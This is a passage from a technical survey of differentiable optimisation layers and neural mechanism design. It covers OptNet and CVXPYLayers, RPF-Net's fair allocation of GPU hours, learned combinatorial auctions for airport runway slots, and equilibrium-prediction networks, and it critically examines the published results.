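If a₁ is positive, then μ₁ is zero, so dμ₁ must be zero and the constraint has no effect. If the constraint binds, a₁ is zero and μ₁ is usually positive, so da₁ must be zero and the constraint acts like an equation. For example, with z = (−0.2, 1.2) the layer returns (0, 1). Here da₁ = 0, and da₂ = 0 because the total is fixed, so the whole Jacobian is zero and no gradient passes through the layer during training. If a₁ and μ₁ are both zero, which happens when z₂ exceeds z₁ by exactly 1, the condition becomes 0 = 0 and the system no longer has a unique solution. The slope is 0.5 on one side of this point and 0 on the other.

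Implicit differentiation therefore gives the layer's exact gradient, but that gradient may not be useful. For a linear programme such as the unsmoothed matching problem, it is zero almost everywhere. A useful gradient needs some curvature in the objective, which comes from the squared distance here, from entropy in the Sinkhorn layer, and from the logarithm in proportional fairness.

### From OptNet to solvers on graphics processors

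Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, brought this method into neural networks for quadratic programmes, which have a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Existing solvers handled one problem at a time, while training requires solving many at once. Their solver ran batches of problems on a graphics processor (GPU) over 100 times faster than the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX. The gradient also took little extra computation. It comes from solving a linear system, where most of the work is factorising the matrix, and the solver has already factorised essentially the same matrix in its last step. In one test, a network with such a layer learned to solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles from examples, without being given the rules.

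OptNet's users had to write their problem in a fixed matrix form. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) removed this requirement with CVXPYLayers. The user writes the problem in ordinary mathematical notation, following rules that guarantee it is convex, and the software translates it into a standard form called a cone programme. The rules also make the translation linear in the inputs, so the backward pass through it only has to multiply by the transpose of a sparse matrix. Differentiating the cone programme's solution requires solving a linear system. Where that system has no unique solution, the software uses a least-squares solution, which may not give a true gradient. Although CVXPYLayers ran on the CPU, it was about as fast as OptNet's solver on dense problems with 128 variables and about five times faster on sparse problems with 1,024.

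Cost remained the main obstacle, because the work of factorising a dense matrix grows with the cube of its size. Later systems reduce it in different ways:

- **A simpler backward pass.** Pan, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *BPQP*, keep only the binding constraints, treat them as equations and rewrite the backward pass as a small quadratic programme that any solver can handle. On problems with 100 variables, their system was up to 21 times faster than existing layers for quadratic programmes and 13.5 times for linear ones, but only 1.7 times for second-order cone programmes, which limit the length of a vector.
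- **No linear system.** Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization*, solve the problem once as usual. They then solve it again with the binding constraints as equations and a small multiple δ of the loss added to the objective. The shift in the solution reveals the gradient, with an error proportional to δ. In the projection example with a₁ as the loss, the solution shifts by (−δ/2, δ/2), and dividing by −δ gives (0.5, −0.5), as before.
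- **Layers for one kind of constraint.** *Pinet* (2025) replaces the general solver with a layer that projects the network's output onto the constraints. On a small test problem, 25 passes through the training data took about ten minutes with CVXPYLayers, 28 seconds with the projection layer on a CPU and 4 seconds on a GPU.
- **Solver and gradient on the GPU.** Healey, Nobel and Boyd (2025), in *Differentiating Through a Quadratic Cone Program*, extend the method to cone programmes with a quadratic objective and provide GPU software. Zhao, Zaretskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)*, built the gradient into a GPU solver at the chipmaker NVIDIA. For investment portfolios of 5,000 assets, one solve with its gradient was 101 to 137 times faster than CVXPYLayers, and 17 to 30 times faster for 1,000 assets.

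NVIDIA's comparison used CVXPYLayers on a CPU, so part of the speed-up comes from the hardware. The CVXPY project, which maintains CVXPYLayers, says version 1.0 can keep its data on the GPU.

### RPF-Net: a learned charge inside the fairness programme

RPF-Net changes the fairness programme by one term:

minimise −Σ w_i × log(v_i1 × a_i1 + … + v_iM × a_iM) + Σ z_im × a_im, under the same constraints as before

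A feed-forward network takes all the reports and budgets and outputs z_im, which acts as a penalty on each unit of resource m allocated to agent i. No money changes hands. When every penalty is zero, RPF-Net is plain proportional fairness. If a penalty is high enough, the programme leaves part of the resource unused. For example, with one agent and one resource, the optimal allocation is 1/z if that is below both the budget and the demand.

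Zeng and colleagues derive the extra term from the misreports it is meant to discourage. Let y_i be the bundle that agent i would obtain with its most profitable misreport. A constraint that keeps the agent's actual bundle from resembling y_i would make lying less attractive, and the KKT conditions turn this constraint into a penalty proportional to y_i. But y_i depends on the mechanism, which itself depends on y_i, so they let the network learn the penalty.

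In the example with two agents, agent 1 gained most by reporting a value just above 0.25 for resource 2. Suppose the network imposes a charge of 2/3 on agent 1's use of resource 1 after this report, and no charge after an honest report of 0.5. The lie then brings agent 1 only 0.25 units of resource 1 instead of 0.375, and its utility is 0.75, the same as for honesty. But an agent whose true value is just above 0.25 faces the same charge, and its utility falls from 0.625 to 0.5. Training has to balance removing the gain from lying against this loss to honest agents.

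The layer's gradient tells training how each charge affects the allocation. For an honest agent 1, the programme sets its share s of resource 1 so that

1/(s + 0.5) − z = 1/(1 − s)

At z = 0 the share is 0.25, and differentiating the equation gives a slope of −9/32, so a charge of 0.1 lowers the share by about 0.03. But a charge on agent 1's use of resource 2 has no effect until it reaches 1/3, because agent 1 values this resource twice as much as agent 2 does. Here too, constraints create regions where the gradient is zero.

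For N agents and M resources, the layer has NM amounts, NM multipliers for the lower limits, NM for the demands and M for the budgets. The backward pass therefore solves 3NM + M equations, or 93 for ten agents and three resources.

The system does not always have a unique solution. The logarithms depend only on the N utilities, so they determine only N combinations of the NM amounts, and binding constraints must determine the rest. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for proportional fairness, the allocation is differentiable if at least NM − N constraints bind and a regularity condition holds. Otherwise they use the shortest solution of the system and call it a subgradient, a stand-in for the slope at a kink. In the example, though, the allocation jumps from (0.375, 1) to (0.625, 0) at a report of 0.25, which a subgradient cannot describe.

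The solver only returns allocations that meet the budgets and demand limits, up to its precision, so these constraints hold for any network weights. An untrained network may be unfair or easy to exploit, but it won't allocate more GPU hours than exist. Truthfulness depends on a regret penalty like RegretNet's, except that the penalty's weight for an agent rises only while that agent's average regret exceeds a chosen tolerance. Zeng and colleagues call this average regret "exploitability".

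### What the experiments found

The main comparison is with ExS-Net, a simpler network that the same group introduced in *Learning Payment-Free Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023). ExS-Net uses RegretNet's softmax for each resource, with an artificial agent as the dummy bidder, whose share the supplier withholds. Each agent receives the smaller of its share of the budget and its demand. ExS-Net has the same training objective as RPF-Net, so the two differ only in the output layer.

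The tests used two agents with two resources, and ten agents with three. Values were drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 1. Each agent wanted a given resource with probability one half, and if it did, its demand was drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 1. The budget for each resource was half the number of agents. The table gives the averages for two agents. The mixture uses a coin toss to choose between plain proportional fairness and partial allocation.

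| Mechanism | Nash welfare | Average regret | Share of resources handed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional fairness | 0.0800 | 0.0037 | 56.6% |
| Partial allocation | 0.0222 | 0 | 26.2% |
| Mixture | 0.0511 | 0.0019 | 41.4% |
| RPF-Net | 0.0797 | 0.0004 | 56.5% |
| RPF-Net, trained on noisy data | 0.0799 | 0.0005 | 56.5% |
| RPF-Net, trained on dishonest reports | 0.0798 | 0.0007 | 56.5% |

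RPF-Net cut regret by 89 percent compared with plain fairness and lost less than half a percent of Nash welfare. The cut was more than 80 percent in both test sizes. RPF-Net also beat ExS-Net and the mixture on all three measures. An ordinary network with a plain softmax did well with two agents, but its Nash welfare collapsed with ten. Plots of the learned rule show that RPF-Net follows the boundaries at which plain fairness switches a resource between agents, but changes the allocation more gradually.

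The last two rows give results when the training data differ from the cases the mechanism is later used on. For the noisy data, Zeng and colleagues added errors from a distribution with frequent extreme values. For the dishonest data, they assumed that the agents had previously faced plain fairness and had always sent their most profitable misreport. Training on these reports nearly doubled RPF-Net's regret, but it was still a fifth of the regret of plain fairness.

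These tests, however, involve little competition. Two agents together ask for 0.55 units of each resource on average, and the budget is 1. Under the stated distributions, all demands fit within the budgets in about 72 percent of cases. In those cases plain fairness gives everyone everything they asked for, so no agent can gain by lying. This explains why plain fairness's average regret is only about 1 percent of an agent's average utility, far below the 17 percent in the example. With ten agents the average demand is 2.75 units and the budget is 5, so conflicts should be rarer still. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how RPF-Net performs when resources are scarce, which is when agents have the most reason to lie.

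The results for partial allocation also look too low. The mechanism withholds nothing when there are enough resources to meet all demands, and with two agents each one always keeps at least half of its fair bundle, so it should hand out roughly 40 percent of the resources rather than the reported 26 percent. Zeng and colleagues report that its welfare drops drastically with ten agents, which is hard to explain when almost every demand can be met. Either the test data differed from the published description or the baseline was weaker than it should have been. The comparison with plain fairness does not depend on this baseline.

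All the non-zero regrets are lower bounds, as in RegretNet's tests. The gradient search for the best lie is especially difficult under plain fairness. In the example, agent 1's utility climbs steadily as its report falls towards 0.25, then drops below what it would get by reporting honestly, so a step that is slightly too long overshoots the best lie.

### What the guarantees cover

Zeng and colleagues prove a generalisation bound on the gap between RPF-Net's average welfare or regret in training and on fresh samples from the same distribution. With L training samples, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, the rate that Dütting and colleagues proved for RegretNet. The bound grows with the number of agents and the size of the network.

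Like RegretNet's, this bound does not cover lies that the search misses. It also applies only to averages, so a few sets of reports may still be highly exploitable. It does not guarantee that training reaches the chosen tolerance, and the trained network sometimes exceeded the tolerance when it was very small.

The proof also needs the layer to be Lipschitz, meaning that the allocation changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the charges. Zeng and colleagues say this follows from their assumption that utilities are bounded, but it does not. Suppose an agent values two resources equally, one unit of each is available, and both charges are 1. Any mix totalling one unit is then optimal. If the charge on resource 1 is slightly lower, the agent gets all of resource 1 and none of resource 2. If it is slightly higher, the agent gets all of resource 2 and none of resource 1. The allocation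 jumps although the utility stays the same. The proof therefore has a gap for inputs near such ties, but the bound may still hold for networks that stay away from them.

A second theorem covers changes in the distribution. If the average regret is at most ε on the training distribution, then on another distribution it is at most

ε + 2 × M × (highest value) × (highest demand) × (distance between the distributions)

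where the distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. With two resources and values and demands of at most 1, a distance of just 0.01 adds 0.04 to the bound, more than ten times the average regret of plain fairness. The theorem is correct, but it is too weak to explain why RPF-Net did well on altered training data. The evidence for that comes from the experiments.

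### Running time

Solving an optimisation problem for every set of reports takes a lot of computation. The table gives times for ten agents and three resources as multiples of ExS-Net's time.

| Mechanism | Training | One allocation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExS-Net | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional fairness | none | 40 |
| RPF-Net | 380 | 115 |
| Partial allocation | none | 310 |

Partial allocation is the slowest to run because it solves the fairness programme once with everyone and then again with each agent left out in turn. ExS-Net's computation grows in proportion to N × M, while RPF-Net's grows at least with the cube of the number of agents, so doubling the agents multiplies it by at least eight. This hardly matters for a weekly division of GPU hours, but RPF-Net would be too slow for anything like Taobao's ad auctions.

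Faster solvers might help. Zeng and colleagues wrote their own gradient code because they concluded that the fairness programme breaks the rules of CVXPYLayers and cannot be reformulated to follow them. But with fixed weights, as in all their experiments, the programme already seems to follow the rules that Agrawal and colleagues published. If the weights vary, the designer can add a variable u_i for each agent's utility, require it to be at most v_i1 × a_i1 + … + v_iM × a_iM, and put w_i × log(u_i) in the objective. RPF-Net could then use the newer GPU solvers, though their reported speed-ups come from other kinds of problem.

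## Combinatorial auctions for airport slots: feasible fractions and their rounding

A runway slot is the right to land or take off at a crowded airport at a set time. Unlike the GPU hours that RPF-Net allocates, a slot cannot be split into usable fractions. An airline needs both a landing slot and a take-off slot, so either one alone is worth little. If the airport sells slots one at a time, the airline has to bid on one without knowing whether it will win the other. A combinatorial auction lets it bid on the pair. Economists proposed such auctions for airport slots as early as 1982.

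Airports rarely use combinatorial auctions to allocate slots. In the United States, airlines keep any slot they use at least 80 percent of the time, and the regulator usually distributes returned slots by lottery. In 2011, as a condition of a slot swap between Delta and US Airways, the government made the two airlines sell some slots by sealed bid, and JetBlue paid $40 million for eight pairs at Washington National. In *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) train neural networks to run a small combinatorial auction for slots. They build on two networks from their 2025 paper, *Advancing Differentiable Economics*.

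### Two constraints on bundles

With m items there are 2^m − 1 non-empty bundles, and each bidder may value every one differently. BundleFlow copes with many more items, but only for one bidder. With several bidders, the network has to output a probability z_iS that bidder i gets bundle S, and these probabilities must meet two constraints:

- **Items.** For each item, the probabilities of all bundles that contain it add up to at most one across all bidders.
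- **Bidders.** Each bidder's probabilities add up to at most one, so she gets at most one bundle. Without this rule she could win the landing slot and the take-off slot as separate bundles, although her bid for the pair is not the sum of the two.

RegretNet's bundle layer takes the smallest of several softmax outputs, and Dütting and colleagues proved that it can produce every allocation that meets both constraints. Pham and colleagues first decide how available each bundle is, then who gets it, and multiply the two:

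1. For each item, a softmax divides the item among the bundles that contain it.
2. A bundle's availability is the smallest share that any of its items gives it.
3. One softmax divides each bundle among the bidders, and another divides each bidder's total among the bundles. The smaller of the two results is the bidder's share of the bundle.
4. The probability z_iS is the availability of the bundle times the bidder's share of it.

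Here is an example with two airlines, one landing slot and one take-off slot:

| | Landing only | Take-off only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landing slot, divided among bundles | 0.2 | – | 0.8 |
| Take-off slot, divided among bundles | – | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Availability of the bundle | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Airline 1's share | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Airline 2's share | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability for airline 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
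| Probability for airline 2 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The fractions allocated sum to 0.71 for the landing slot and 0.81 for the take-off slot. Airline 1 wins at least one slot with probability 0.54, and airline 2 with probability 0.35.

Both constraints hold for any weights. An airline's shares add up to at most one, and multiplying them by availabilities cannot increase them. A bundle's shares also add up to at most one, so the total allocation of an item is at most the total availability of the bundles that contain it. The first softmax keeps that total availability at one or below.

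The product rules out some useful lotteries that RegretNet's layer allows. Suppose the best auction gives an airline the landing slot alone half the time and the pair half the time. The availabilities of these two bundles add up to at most one, and so do the airline's shares of them. If the two products are equal, neither can exceed 0.25, so the airline gets nothing at least half the time. The product can still come arbitrarily close to any deterministic outcome.

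In 2025, Pham and colleagues applied the first softmax across items instead of across bundles, and their proof showed only that an item's total allocation was at most the number of bundles containing it, rather than at most one. The 2026 version corrects both the layer and the proof.

### Three networks

All three networks end in this layer and differ in how they process the bids. CANet is a feed-forward network that takes all the bids as one long list. CAFormer is a transformer that treats bidders and items as sets, so their order does not matter.

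CAGraph is a new graph in which each node pairs one bidder with one bundle. A line joins two nodes that cannot both win, because they belong to the same bidder or their bundles share an item. With two bidders and two items, there are six nodes and 13 of the 15 possible lines are present. The network repeatedly updates each node's numbers using a weighted average of the numbers at the nodes joined to it, and it learns the weights. These updates give the network information about which bids compete, but only the output layer enforces the constraints.

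Payments are a learned fraction of the reported value, and training uses a regret penalty, as in RegretNet. The objective is λ × revenue + (1 − λ) × total value.

### Feasible fractions that are not a lottery

RegretNet's unit-demand allocations are always lotteries over real assignments, by Birkhoff's theorem. In 2025 Pham and colleagues relied on the same theorem for bundles, but it does not cover bundles that overlap. Their 2026 paper gives a counterexample with three items and three bundles. In airport terms, three airlines want slots at 08:00, 10:00 and 17:00:

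| | 08:00 | 10:00 | 17:00 | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline 1 gets | yes | yes | | 0.5 |
| Airline 2 gets | | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| Airline 3 gets | yes | | yes | 0.5 |
| Total for the slot | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

Every slot total is one and every airline total is 0.5, so both constraints hold. But any two of the pairs share a slot, so only one airline can win at a time. In a real lottery the three chances would add up to at most one, whereas here they add up to 1.5. The output layer can come arbitrarily close to this allocation.

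Budish and colleagues found a condition that rules out such cases. The constraints must split into two families, and any two constraints in the same family must cover either separate sets of probabilities or one set inside the other. In an ordinary matching, the rows form one family and the columns the other. The three slot constraints above overlap without containing one another, so they would need three families. Budish, Che and colleagues (2012) prove the result in *Online Appendices for Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*. They show that, under the condition, every square block of the constraint table has determinant 0, 1 or −1, so the corners of the feasible set are whole numbers. The table of three slots and three pairs has determinant 2, and at one corner of its feasible set all three probabilities are one half. The problem also arises without payments. In *Efficiency, Envy, and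 Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), participants get random budgets to buy bundles at fixed prices, and the resulting lotteries generally cannot be combined into feasible allocations.

The product layer has this problem only with three or more bidders. Suppose airline 1 gets only the landing slot half the time and only the take-off slot half the time, while airline 2 gets both slots half the time. This meets both constraints but is not a lottery, because any two of the three outcomes clash. For two bidders and two items, the RegretNet work added a third constraint to exclude such cases, which the product satisfies automatically. If the pair has availability p, each single slot has availability at most 1 − p. Airline 1's chances of a single slot then total at most 1 − p, and the chances of anyone getting the pair total at most p, so the sum never exceeds one. A similar argument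 works for two bidders and any number of items, because the availabilities of two bundles that share an item total at most one.

### Rounding to real schedules

For these cases, Pham and colleagues use a greedy version of the procedure that splits a doubly stochastic matrix into matchings. At each step it extracts the real schedule that carries the most remaining probability. If the schedules' weights add up to less than one, the procedure assigns the shortfall to selling nothing. If they add up to more than one, it divides each weight by their sum.

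In the example with three airlines, the rounding procedure extracts three schedules with weight 0.5 each, then divides the weights by 1.5. Each airline's chance of winning drops from one half to one third. The residual, the sum of these differences, is 0.5. The expected total value changes by at most the residual times the highest bundle value.

Each step has to find the best schedule, a problem that becomes intractable as slots and airlines are added. The airport test has only 65 schedules, so the program can check them all. Pham and colleagues retrained a CAGraph network and rounded its allocations for 20,000 test cases. The largest residual was about 10⁻¹⁴, which is floating-point error, and the weights never added up to more than one. Every allocation tested was therefore a valid lottery over schedules, although the layer does not guarantee this. On average, a lottery used 15.5 schedules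 and left a 31 percent chance of selling nothing. These checks cover only the retrained network, not the networks that produced the revenue figures.

The auction charges each winner a fixed fraction of its bid, as in RegretNet's lotteries, so an airline that loses the draw pays nothing.

### Tests with simulated bidders

The synthetic tests have two bidders. In the additive setting, values are uniform on [0, 1]. In the other two settings, a bundle is worth the sum of its items plus a random amount between −1 and 1. In the symmetric setting, item values lie between 1 and 2 for both bidders. In the asymmetric setting, the second bidder's item values lie between 1 and 5 instead. The table shows revenue, except in the last column, which gives CAGraph's measured regret.

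| Setting, items | VCG | Best affine maximiser found by search | CANet | CAFormer | CAGraph | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive, 2 | 0.667 | 0.866 | 0.879 | 0.891 | 1.111 | 0.008 |
| Symmetric, 2 | 2.405 | 2.770 | 2.904 | 2.919 | 3.202 | 0.001 |
| Symmetric, 5 | 5.838 | 7.280 | 7.304 | 7.318 | 7.774 | 0.005 |
| Asymmetric, 2 | 2.847 | 4.240 | 4.285 | 4.403 | 4.844 | 0.003 |
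| Asymmetric, 5 | 6.987 | 11.140 | 11.393 | 11.534 | 12.123 | 0.006 |

The headline gain of 73.5 percent over VCG comes from the last row, where VCG does badly because the weaker bidder sets the stronger one's prices. CAGraph's gain over the best affine maximiser is 8.8 percent, but that baseline is also weak. For five items, Pham and colleagues fitted the affine maximisers to only 100 sampled value combinations, while the 2025 networks had 640,000. In the additive setting with two items, the same search methods earned at most 0.786, less than the 0.833 from selling each item separately.

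The first row gives reason to doubt the rest. Kolesnikov, Sandomirskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Beckmann's approach to multi-item multi-bidder auctions*, computed that the optimal auction for this setting earns about 0.881, which is 5.7 percent more than separate sales. That limit holds even for auctions in which honest bidding is best only on average over the rivals' values, a weaker requirement than the one used here. CAGraph's 1.111 exceeds the limit by 26 percent, far more than RegretNet exceeded its upper bound, so bidders must be able to gain by lying. Pham and colleagues accept that a small measured regret does not prove truthfulness, but they still present 1.111 as an improvement over the other networks. No such limit is known for the bundle settings, where the gains over CAFormer are 5 to 10 percent.

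The results for CANet and CAFormer are identical in the 2025 and 2026 papers, so Pham and colleagues may have trained those two networks with the older layer.

### The Washington National case

The airport test has four airlines (JetBlue, Frontier, Spirit and Sun Country) and four slots, at 08:00, 10:00, 17:00 and 22:00. Airlines can bid on any two slots or all four, which makes seven bundles. Pham and colleagues estimated each airline's value for a bundle from public data on fares, seats and distances. They assigned the airline's flights to the slots as profitably as possible, with equal numbers of arrivals and departures. The values are operating profits, so they cannot be compared with JetBlue's $40 million, which is a price for holding slots for years. They trained the networks on 80,000 simulated cases.

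The table shows expected results before rounding, in thousands of dollars. The last row is the difference between the first two.

| | VCG | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 139 | 150 | 370 | 376 | 391 |
| Total value | 819 | 814 | 635 | 625 | 418 |
| Left to the airlines | 680 | 664 | 265 | 249 | 27 |

The gain of about 180 percent over VCG comes from the last column, where the auction loses half of the total value and the airlines keep almost nothing. Setting λ = 0.25 would give the regulator most of the extra revenue with much smaller losses.

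Pham and colleagues also trained networks to equalise the airlines' profits. With λ = 1, the strongest fairness target reduced revenue by only 4.3 percent. But the total value in that auction was $379,313 and the revenue was $379,054, which left the four airlines a combined profit of $259. The auction was fair mainly because the airlines had almost no profit left, and Pham and colleagues warn against using λ = 1 without protecting the bidders' surplus.

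An auction that takes nearly everything should give airlines a strong reason to bid lower, yet the measured regret was close to zero. The search may have missed profitable lies, or the low regret may come from how the data were simulated. As published, the formula for an airline's values uses one random multiplier for each time of day, shared by all four airlines. Three airlines' bids then almost reveal the fourth's values, so the auction can set the fourth airline's price just below its value, regardless of its own bid. Real airlines have private information about their costs and routes that rivals' bids do not reveal, so a real auction could not extract as much without giving them a reason to lie. If the multipliers are shared, a truthful auction could earn close to the full $819,000 in the simulation, far more than $391,000.

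Rounding makes the revenue uneven. Pham and colleagues drew 1,000 lotteries over the 20,000 test cases:

| Revenue | Mean | 25th percentile | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCG | $139,599 | $122,366 | $141,425 |
| Learned auction, before rounding | $390,357 | $336,750 | $374,910 |
| Learned auction, lottery | $390,605 | $0 | $429,735 |
| Learned auction, full assignment | $536,328 | $411,399 | $487,287 |

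The lottery preserves average revenue, but at least a quarter of the draws earn nothing. In the full-assignment variant, the auctioneer redraws until at least one airline wins, which raises average revenue to $536,328, or 284.2 percent above VCG. Both figures assume that the airlines still bid honestly.

### Regret after rounding

Nobody has measured how much an airline could gain by lying in the rounded auction, which is the one it would actually face. The regret figures for the airport, at most $56 on average in any configuration, are for the network's output before rounding, and even there they are only lower bounds. Pham and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The rounded auction always produces a feasible schedule and never charges a winner more than its bid, but there is no evidence yet that it is even approximately truthful.

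For the plain lottery, the gap in the evidence is fairly narrow. If the rounding reproduces the network's probabilities exactly, an airline's expected allocation and payment are unchanged, and so is its regret. The audit found exact rounding at honest bids but did not test dishonest ones, so an airline might gain by choosing a bid for which the rounding is inexact.

A more serious problem is that the full-assignment variant, which has the highest revenue, removes one of the main reasons to bid honestly. Suppose an airline values a pair of slots at $100,000. If it bids honestly, it wins for certain and pays $60,000, for a profit of $40,000. If it bids $60,000, it wins half the time and pays $30,000 when it does, for an expected profit of $35,000, so honest bidding is better. The chance of selling nothing discourages low bids, as a reserve price does. If the auctioneer instead redraws until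 somebody wins, and no other airline is in the lottery, the low bid wins every time and brings a profit of $70,000.

An older method by Lavi and Swamy, described in *Fast Convex Decomposition for Truthful Social Welfare Approximation* (Kraft, Fadaei and Bichler, 2014), avoids the uncertainty by multiplying every fractional allocation by the same factor, small enough that the result is always a lottery. *Towards More Practical Linear Programming-based Techniques for Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2014) combines it with payments proportional to the value won, much like those of Pham and colleagues. The factor does not depend on the bids, so it shrinks the profit from every possible report by the same proportion and leaves the best report unchanged. The greedy procedure, by contrast, divides by a sum that bids can change. The lottery must match the scaled allocation exactly, so Kraft and colleagues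 scale down slightly further and correct the remaining error.

Such scaling makes an auction truthful on average over the lottery only if the fractional auction was already truthful. *Truthful Assignment without Money* (2010) notes that VCG on the fractional problem meets this condition. CAGraph does not, but its regret would be scaled by the same factor instead of being unknown. But the three-airline example requires a factor of at most two thirds, so the airport would have to withhold at least a third of every allocation, even in cases that need no rounding.

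## Participants' responses and market prices as layers

The revenue figures for the airport auction depend on airlines bidding honestly, although honest bidding may not be their best strategy in the rounded auction. Instead of relying on honest bids, a designer can predict how participants will bid. The earlier mechanisms don't need this prediction because a truthful bidder reports her value. The revelation principle justifies searching only among truthful mechanisms, since a truthful mechanism can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of another mechanism. In an equilibrium, no participant gains by changing only her own strategy. But the principle can fail when bidders are restricted in which bids they can submit, and a platform may be committed to a format such as the first-price auction.

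Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have values drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. Without a minimum bid, each bids half her value in equilibrium, and the seller earns 0.333 on average. If the seller sets a minimum bid r, a bidder with a value v above r raises her bid to v/2 + r²/(2v), and revenue becomes 1/3 + r² − 4r³/3, which peaks at 0.417 when r = 0.5. If the bids stayed at half of each value, revenue would be (1 − 8r³)/3 for r up to 0.5, which falls as r rises. A gradient that holds the bids fixed therefore has the wrong sign for every r between 0 and 0.5, and the correct gradient has to include the change in equilibrium bids.

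### Why Nash equilibria are awkward

In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently and none can gain by switching alone. Suppose two players each have a one-hour job and choose between two machines. If they choose the same machine, a coin toss decides whose job runs first, so each waits 1.5 hours on average for their job to finish. The designer wants to minimise the makespan, the time until the last job is done, and can charge a tax, measured in hours of waiting, for using machine 1.

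Without a tax there are three Nash equilibria. In two of them the players use different machines, and in the third each picks a machine at random. At any tax above 0.5, the only equilibrium is for both players to use machine 2. If a designer follows one of the equilibria in which the players use different machines, the makespan stays at 1 hour until the tax passes 0.5, then jumps to 2 hours. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, give this instability and the difficulty of computing Nash equilibria as reasons to use a broader equilibrium concept.

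In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a plan for all players from a known distribution and privately tells each player her part. Nobody gains by disobeying after hearing her instruction. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player must decide before hearing her instruction whether to follow the mediator or commit to a fixed action, and nobody gains by opting out. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one. In the example, the mediator could toss a coin between the two split plans.

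These conditions are linear in the probabilities of the plans, so any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. Correlated equilibria therefore form a single connected set, whereas Nash equilibria can be isolated points.

### Choosing the equilibrium with the highest entropy

The designer still has to select one equilibrium from the set. Thoma and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability over the plans as evenly as the conditions allow. It is unique because an even mixture of two such equilibria would also be an equilibrium, with higher entropy.

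They also let each player gain up to a small amount ε by deviating. With ε = 0, the set can shrink to a single point, and the selected equilibrium can jump. With ε above zero, the selected equilibrium changes by at most a fixed multiple of any small change in the payoffs, so by Rademacher's theorem it has a derivative with respect to the payoffs almost everywhere. The table gives the expected makespan, in hours, for the two-job example.

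| Tax on machine 1 | Nash equilibria | Highest-entropy correlated equilibrium, ε = 0 | Same, ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 and 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 and 1.58 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 and 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| 0.55 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.6 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

As the tax passes 0.5, the makespan jumps from 1.33 to 2 when ε = 0, but rises steeply and continuously when ε = 0.01. With ε = 0.01, if a training program set the tax too high, the gradient would therefore lead it back to a lower makespan.

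### A pretrained network in place of the solver

A convex solver can compute a game's highest-entropy equilibrium, and implicit differentiation can give its gradient, but Thoma and colleagues consider this approach impractical for large games. They instead train a network, the differentiable equilibrium block, to map any payoffs to that equilibrium. They then freeze the block and train a second network, the mechanism generator, which takes a problem as input and outputs the rules of a game. The block predicts how people will play the game, and the designer's loss is backpropagated through the block to update the generator.

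The design of the block comes from Marris, Gemp and colleagues (2022), in *Turbocharging Solution Concepts*. It outputs a non-negative weight α for every possible deviation, and a formula turns the weights into probabilities:

probability of a plan ∝ exp(−Σ α × gain from that deviation under the plan)

In the example with a tax of 0.2 and ε = 0, only the deviation of leaving machine 1 has a positive weight, about 0.50 for each player. If both players are on machine 1, each would gain 0.7 by leaving, so that plan gets the factor exp(−0.50 × 1.4) = 0.50. In a split plan, the player on machine 1 would lose 0.3 by leaving, so each split plan gets exp(0.50 × 0.3) = 1.16. The plan with both on machine 2 gets 1. Dividing each factor by their sum gives probabilities of 0.13 for both on machine 1, 0.30 for each split plan and 0.26 for both on machine 2.

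The correct weights minimise a known convex loss, so the block can learn from random games without solved examples. Marris and colleagues measured the block's error as half the total absolute difference between its probabilities and the exact ones. For coarse correlated equilibria in games with 16 actions per player, this error averaged 0.0034, compared with 0.2014 for a uniform guess. Their iterative solver took about 0.05 seconds per game, while the network solved 4,096 games in 0.0025 seconds. Thoma and colleagues trained their generators on 64 games per step for one or two million steps. The iterative solver would take about 37 days to solve the 64 million games in one million steps one after another.

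Marris and colleagues trained a separate network for each size of game, and a network trained on 8×8 games did worse than a uniform guess on 4×4 games. Thoma and colleagues trained on all sizes from 2×2 to 16×16 at once. They used one block for correlated equilibria and another for coarse correlated equilibria, both with ε = 0.01.

### Contracts, schedules and games with a chosen equilibrium

Thoma and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with two players:

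- **Contracts.** An employer (the "principal") sees only the outcome of the players' work, not who did what. The generator sets a non-negative payment to each player for each of 2 to 10 outcomes. The baseline is to offer no payments.
- **Machine scheduling.** This is the two-job example with random job times and 2 to 12 machines. The generator sets a tax for every combination of choices. The baseline is no tax.
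- **Inverse equilibrium.** The generator receives a target distribution over plans and has to produce a game whose equilibrium matches it. The baseline is the uniform distribution.

They computed the equilibrium of each generated game twice, with the block and with the exact solver ECOS. They also ran a local search from each solution to see how much it could still improve. The table gives the rise in the principal's expected profit for contracts, the change in makespan for scheduling, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target for the inverse task. This divergence is zero for a perfect match and 0.400 for the uniform baseline.

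| Task | Equilibrium | Judged by the block | Judged by ECOS | ECOS, after local search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
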